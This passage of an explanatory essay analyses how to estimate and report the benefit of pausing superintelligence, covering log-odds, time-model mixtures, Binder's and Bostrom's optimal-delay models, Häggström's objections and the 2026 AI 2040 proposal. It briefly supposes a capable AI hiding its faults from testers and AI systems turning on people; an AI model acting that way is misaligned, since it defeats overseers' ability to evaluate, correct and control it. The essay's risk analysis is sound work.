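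before subtracting its cost. Only the difference between the probabilities appears in the formula, so the value depends on percentage points even if someone reached *p*₁ by multiplying. Raising a 0.1% chance to 0.2% doubles the odds but adds only 0.1 points. Raising 30% to 33% multiplies the odds by just 1.15 but adds 3 points. If success would save eight billion lives, going from 0.1% to 0.2% saves 8 million on average, and going from 30% to 33% saves 240 million.

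People still need ratios to work out how many percentage points an action adds at a given baseline, so it is safer to multiply first and subtract at the end.

### Log-odds as a goal

Yudkowsky has proposed, partly as a joke, that people measure their efforts by how much they add to humanity's log-odds of survival. By this measure, a project that doubles a tiny chance adds one bit, even if the chance rounds to 0% both before and after. Yudkowsky thinks humanity's chance is so low that almost every project looks worthless when measured in percentage points.

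Defenders of the proposal mostly treat it as a short-term guide and still want to maximise the probability itself in the long run. Suppose ten advances would each double the odds of success, together raising a 0.1% chance to about 51%. Whichever came first would add 0.1 percentage points and whichever came last 16.7, although all ten contributed equally. Counting progress in bits gives each advance the same credit.

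Percentage points can also give each advance equal credit, if people ask how much it adds to the final probability. If the other nine are certain to happen, any one of the ten adds 16.7 points. If there is a 10% chance that all nine others happen and a 90% chance that none does, it adds about 1.8 points. But someone who believes this should already have a baseline of 3.5%, because the other advances might happen anyway. People who expect further gains should include the chance of those gains in their baseline.

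Another defence compares the proposal to gambling. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling a gambler's money and a 49% chance of losing it all increases expected wealth by 2%. But a gambler who takes ten such bets has only a 0.12% chance of having any money left. Gamblers who expect many more bets therefore often do better by maximising the logarithm of their wealth. The comparison supports log-odds as long as people expect more chances to multiply the odds and few chances to gain a large number of points at once, so it does not support using them in a final decision, such as whether to switch on a superintelligent system.

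Some readers also see the proposal as a warning against desperate plans. At a 0.1% baseline, a reckless plan with a supposed 2% chance of success looks attractive, and people who badly want a plan may invent that estimate. Log-odds don't prevent this mistake, because going from 0.1% to 2% is a gain of more than four bits, so the remedy is to check the estimate itself.

Someone who maximises log-odds as a goal in its own right can rank gambles differently depending on whether they average before or after taking the log-odds. An even chance of a 0.1% or a 1% probability of success averages 0.55%, which is better than a known 0.5%. But the gamble's mean log-odds are −5.75, compared with −5.29 for the known 0.5%, so someone who maximises mean log-odds would reject it. With eight billion lives at stake, rejecting it would save 4 million fewer lives on average. If they averaged the probabilities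 first, the log-odds would be −5.20 and they would accept the gamble.

They would also have a reason to avoid information. Someone who estimates a 0.55% chance of success and then learns whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1% loses about 0.8 bits of log-odds on average, even though learning this does no harm and might help them choose a better plan. Above 50% the bias reverses, and a person maximising log-odds accepts gambles that lower the average probability of success.

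Choosing work by how much it adds to the log-odds can also direct effort to the wrong scenarios, because a pessimist's most valuable work may be work that helps only if the pessimism is mistaken. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the chance of success is 0.1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 30%. Work that doubles the odds in the first case adds 0.09 percentage points to the overall chance of success. Work that raises 30% to 33% in the second case adds 0.3 points, over three times as much, but on average it adds only about a forty-fifth as many bits of log-odds.

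### Averaging the gain over time models

People who are unsure which time model is right can weight the gain under each one. Suppose the pessimist gives 50% to one discovery at a constant rate, 30% to three discoveries, 15% to odds that double every 2.5 years, and 5% to failure that shrinks by 5% of itself each year. From a 1% baseline, the average gain from a ten-year pause is

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 4.8 + 0.15 × 12.9 + 0.05 × 39.7 ≈ 5.9 points.

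The model with 5% of the weight contributes a third of the total. Moving four percentage points of weight from it to the constant-rate model would lower the average to 4.3 points, while moving five percentage points from the constant-rate model to it would raise the average to 7.8. The pessimist also sees an even chance that the gain is only 1 point.

*Dissolving AI Risk* argues that means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, but calculating expected value still requires the ordinary weighted average. Using the geometric mean of the gains, about 2.8 points, would understate the expected benefit by half.

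Whether such a sensitive average should guide action depends on how close it is to the point where the decision changes. Suppose a ten-year delay causes 600 million deaths, as in the rough calculation about the pause. That is 7.5% of eight billion people, so the pause has to raise the probability of success by 7.5 percentage points to break even. The average gain of 5.9 points is too small, but it would reach 7.5 if the last model had a weight of about 9% instead of 5%. Few people can tell a 5% belief from a 9% one, so it would be better to investigate that model than to act on the average. The main question is whether a pause would let researchers start work they couldn't do before.

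### What waiting costs a pessimist

Counting all 600 million deaths during the ten-year pause as lives lost to delay is a mistake at a low baseline, because most of those people wouldn't survive an immediate launch either. With a 1% chance of success, launching now saves an average of 80 million of the eight billion people alive. After ten years, 7.4 billion of them are left, and saving an average of 80 million requires a 1.08% chance of success. The pause therefore saves more lives if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.08 percentage points. All four models in the pessimist's average give a larger gain than that, so their weights no longer affect the decision.

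The change in percentage points is enough to judge an action only if the action leaves the value of success unchanged. If waiting changes that value from *V*₀ to *V*₁ and the probability of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, we should compare *p*₀ × *V*₀ with *p*₁ × *V*₁. Here *V*₀/*V*₁ is 8/7.4, so a pause is worthwhile if it multiplies the probability of success by more than about 1.08. That requires a gain of 4.1 points from a 50% baseline and 7.3 points from 90%. Points are still the right measure for costs people pay whether or not alignment succeeds, such as the money spent on enforcing a pause.

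The same reasoning gives a rule for how long to wait. Binder's 2021 model of when to switch on a superintelligent system assumes that other dangers destroy humanity at a rate *m* per year, and that switching on the system either secures the future or ends it. Write *p*(*t*) for the chance that a system launched at time *t* is aligned. The chance of reaching that date and then succeeding is

exp(−*mt*) × *p*(*t*).

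Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date as the time when

*p*′(*t*) / *p*(*t*) = *m*,

where *p*′(*t*) is the yearly increase in the chance of alignment. People should wait as long as this chance is growing by a larger share of itself each year than the yearly risk from everything else. With one discovery at a constant rate, the first year of a pause raises the pessimist's chance from 1% to 1.1%, an increase of about 10% of itself. An optimist at 90% who gains half a point in a year has an increase of only 0.6%. Waiting is therefore easier to justify from a low baseline, even when it adds fewer points.

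### Bostrom's optimal delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what launch date would be best for people alive today. His basic model assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which implies a 2.5% annual risk of death. A successful launch would reduce this risk to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A failed launch would kill everyone. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy unless the risk of failure was above 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years.

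When waiting is possible, Bostrom uses the earlier model in which the probability of failure shrinks by a fixed share *g* each year. Write *F* for the initial probability of failure, *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the annual risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *r* for −ln(1 − *g*). The best delay is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*F*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. Rearranging the formula shows that people should launch once the probability of failure falls to

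(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The table gives this threshold and some of the delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the paper's initial risks converted into baseline probabilities of success.

| Yearly fall in failure | Launch when failure reaches | From 80% | From 50% | From 20% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | 58.1 years |
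| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, while intermediate rates favour the longest delays. If the risk of failure falls by only 1% a year, waiting adds so little safety that people should accept a 69% risk, and a 50% baseline is already below that. If the risk falls by 90% a year, they should wait until it reaches 1%, but from the same baseline that takes less than two years.

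This pattern does not hold for the pessimist. Launching at a 1% chance of success gives people 14 years of life on average, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches, so slow progress leads to a very long wait. Even the constant-rate model, in which failure falls by 0.1% a year, justifies a pause of 58 years. Under that model, a ten-year pause raises average remaining life from 14 years to about 30. On the pessimist's numbers, Bostrom's paper supports a longer pause than the advocate wanted, despite its reputation for favouring speed.

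### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The constant 2.5% annual risk of death exaggerates the harm of short delays. Applied to eight billion people, it implies 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year. The best launch date depends on the death rate at launch. For someone at an 80% baseline who expects failure to fall by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years. People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, which shortens the best delay somewhat. If the rate has risen to 1% a year by the launch date, the best delay is still almost nine years.

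Value judgements can matter as much, and no estimate of alignment success can settle them. At a 50% baseline, with failure falling by 1% a year, immediate launch is best in the basic model. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, immediate launch is best again.

A more detailed version of the model lets the speed of safety progress vary. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system, so the chance of failure might fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for another year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If AGI is available immediately, the best pause is then 1.3 years when the chance of success starts at 50%, and 6.3 years when it starts at 1%. This is the basis for Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and pausing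 before its full release. But these rates would raise a 1% chance of success to 48% in the first 1.3 years. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades of theory, or that a capable system would hide its faults from the people testing it, has no reason to accept those rates.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing an explosive advance in AI when it ends. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more, and a temporary ban might become permanent. An estimator can include these outcomes in the mixture. If there is a 20% chance that the pause destroys all hope of success, and otherwise the chance rises to the 6.9% implied by the pessimist's average gain, the overall chance is 5.5%, which is still well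 above the pessimist's initial 1%. For an optimist who starts at 80%, a pause with the same 20% chance of ruin could at best break even, since the overall chance would be only 80% even if success were otherwise certain.

### Objections to counting only existing people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis covers only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the huge number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom states this limit and leaves the wider analysis for later work. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, because policymakers may act on it before the wider analysis exists.

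Binder's condition shows how much this choice matters. If the goal is humanity's survival, *m* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which is far below an individual's risk of death. If *m* is 0.1% and the risk of failure falls by 10% a year, the pessimist should wait about 44 years and launch when the risk of failure has fallen to about 1%. In Bostrom's basic model, the wait is 16 years and the risk at launch is 19%.

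Häggström also argues that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, though it is plausible that people don't value their lives the way the basic model assumes. Bostrom tested versions in which extra years matter less to people who already have many, and the delays grew only moderately. Häggström also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A better estimate of the risk wouldn't resolve this objection, because the objection is about who has the right to take the risk.

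### The 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a plan for a delay as long as the one in the original dispute. *AI 2040* describes how the American and Chinese governments could postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* names Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among the plan's six authors. The group recommends a verified slowdown, open safety research and the spread of AI across more companies and countries. The announcement doesn't give a probability of success with or without the delay. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve problems, which implies a higher chance of success but doesn't quantify the increase. The group's August follow-up, *How to pace the US frontier*, offers what the group calls tentative proposals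 for domestic regulation.

In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under the plan. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people. These figures describe different events, since AI systems could turn on people without causing total catastrophe, and a catastrophe could have other causes. If someone still treats them as a fall in the probability of failure from 50% to 15%, the pessimist's 1% chance of success rises to anything from 1.7% to 70%, depending on which measure of the improvement stays the same.

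Kokotajlo's account of how delay would help narrows this range somewhat. He doubts that a decade of research by humans alone would be enough, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with huge numbers of trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person. On this view, the delay helps mainly by giving people time to make AI researchers they can trust. A pessimist who thinks they would fail at that should expect little from the rest of the delay.

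The plan puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for it has to multiply its benefit by how much the campaign raises that chance. If the pause adds 5.9 percentage points and a campaign raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 11%, the campaign adds about 0.06 points. With eight billion lives at stake, that is almost 5 million lives on average, before subtracting the people who would die during the delay.

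Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some text to the plan, explains why the delay shouldn't last much longer than a decade or two. Arms agreements often collapse, and by this account the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, though the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades. A country might also hide about 1.5% of its AI chips and use them to build dangerous AI in a little over a decade, and better technology will make such projects easier to hide. Meanwhile, the risk from AI falls and the risk from other dangers rises until the two "meet in the middle". Taken literally, that is the wrong stopping rule, because Binder's condition compares what one more year adds to safety with the danger in that year, and the two total risks can be equal long before or after the yearly gain and the yearly danger are.

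The chance that a deal collapses matters more under some time models than others. If a ten-year pause ends after five years, the constant-rate model still gives about half of the expected gain. If failure shrinks by 5% a year, the pause adds 22 of the expected 40 points. But if the odds of success double every 2.5 years, five years add only 2.9 of the expected 12.9 points. Someone who relies on that model should care a great deal about whether the agreement will last.

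### How to report an estimate

The pessimist's average over time models takes the chance of success from 1% to 6.9%. A supporter of the pause could truthfully call this an almost sevenfold improvement, while an opponent could truthfully say that it reduces the chance of failure by only 6%. Listeners who hear either description without the baseline can't work out the other. The baseline and the number of points are enough to calculate every ratio, but a reader who starts from a different baseline also needs to know how the pause is supposed to help. A full report might look like this:

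| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI systems more capable than humans pursue the goals their developers intended |
| Baseline | 1%, if advanced AI arrives in year ten |
| Probability with the pause | 6.9%, if it arrives in year twenty |
| Gain | 5.9 percentage points |
| Ratios | Success ratio 6.9, odds ratio 7.3 |
| Structure | One missing discovery (50%), three that are all needed (30%), quality rising towards a threshold (15%), a new kind of work that the pause makes possible (5%) |
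| Time models | Chances of 2.0%, 5.8%, 13.9% and 41% in year twenty, in the same order |
| Most sensitive assumption | The 5% weight on a new kind of work, which supplies a third of the gain |

Reporting the separate results lets a reader substitute other weights. It also makes errors easier to find, since many wrong calculations leave visible signs.

| Sign | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| A probability is above 100% or below zero | Someone added large chances, or applied a gain from one baseline to another where it can't fit |
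| A plan is more likely to succeed than its least likely requirement | Someone added or averaged requirements that must all hold |
| The chance that any of several routes works is lower than the chance of the best one | Someone multiplied the chances of success instead of the chances of failure |
| Splitting one stage into two changes the total | The estimates for later stages don't assume that the earlier ones happened |
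| Five reports of one experiment move the estimate five times | Someone multiplied likelihood ratios that aren't independent |
| A mixture of models gives a result outside their range | The weights don't sum to one, or someone multiplied where the models' answers needed averaging |
| The speaker claims the same gain in points at every baseline but can't say which failures the pause prevents | Someone carried over a number without its mechanism |
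| The time model gives the wrong baseline when applied to the first ten years | Someone assumed a faster rate for the pause without explaining what changes |
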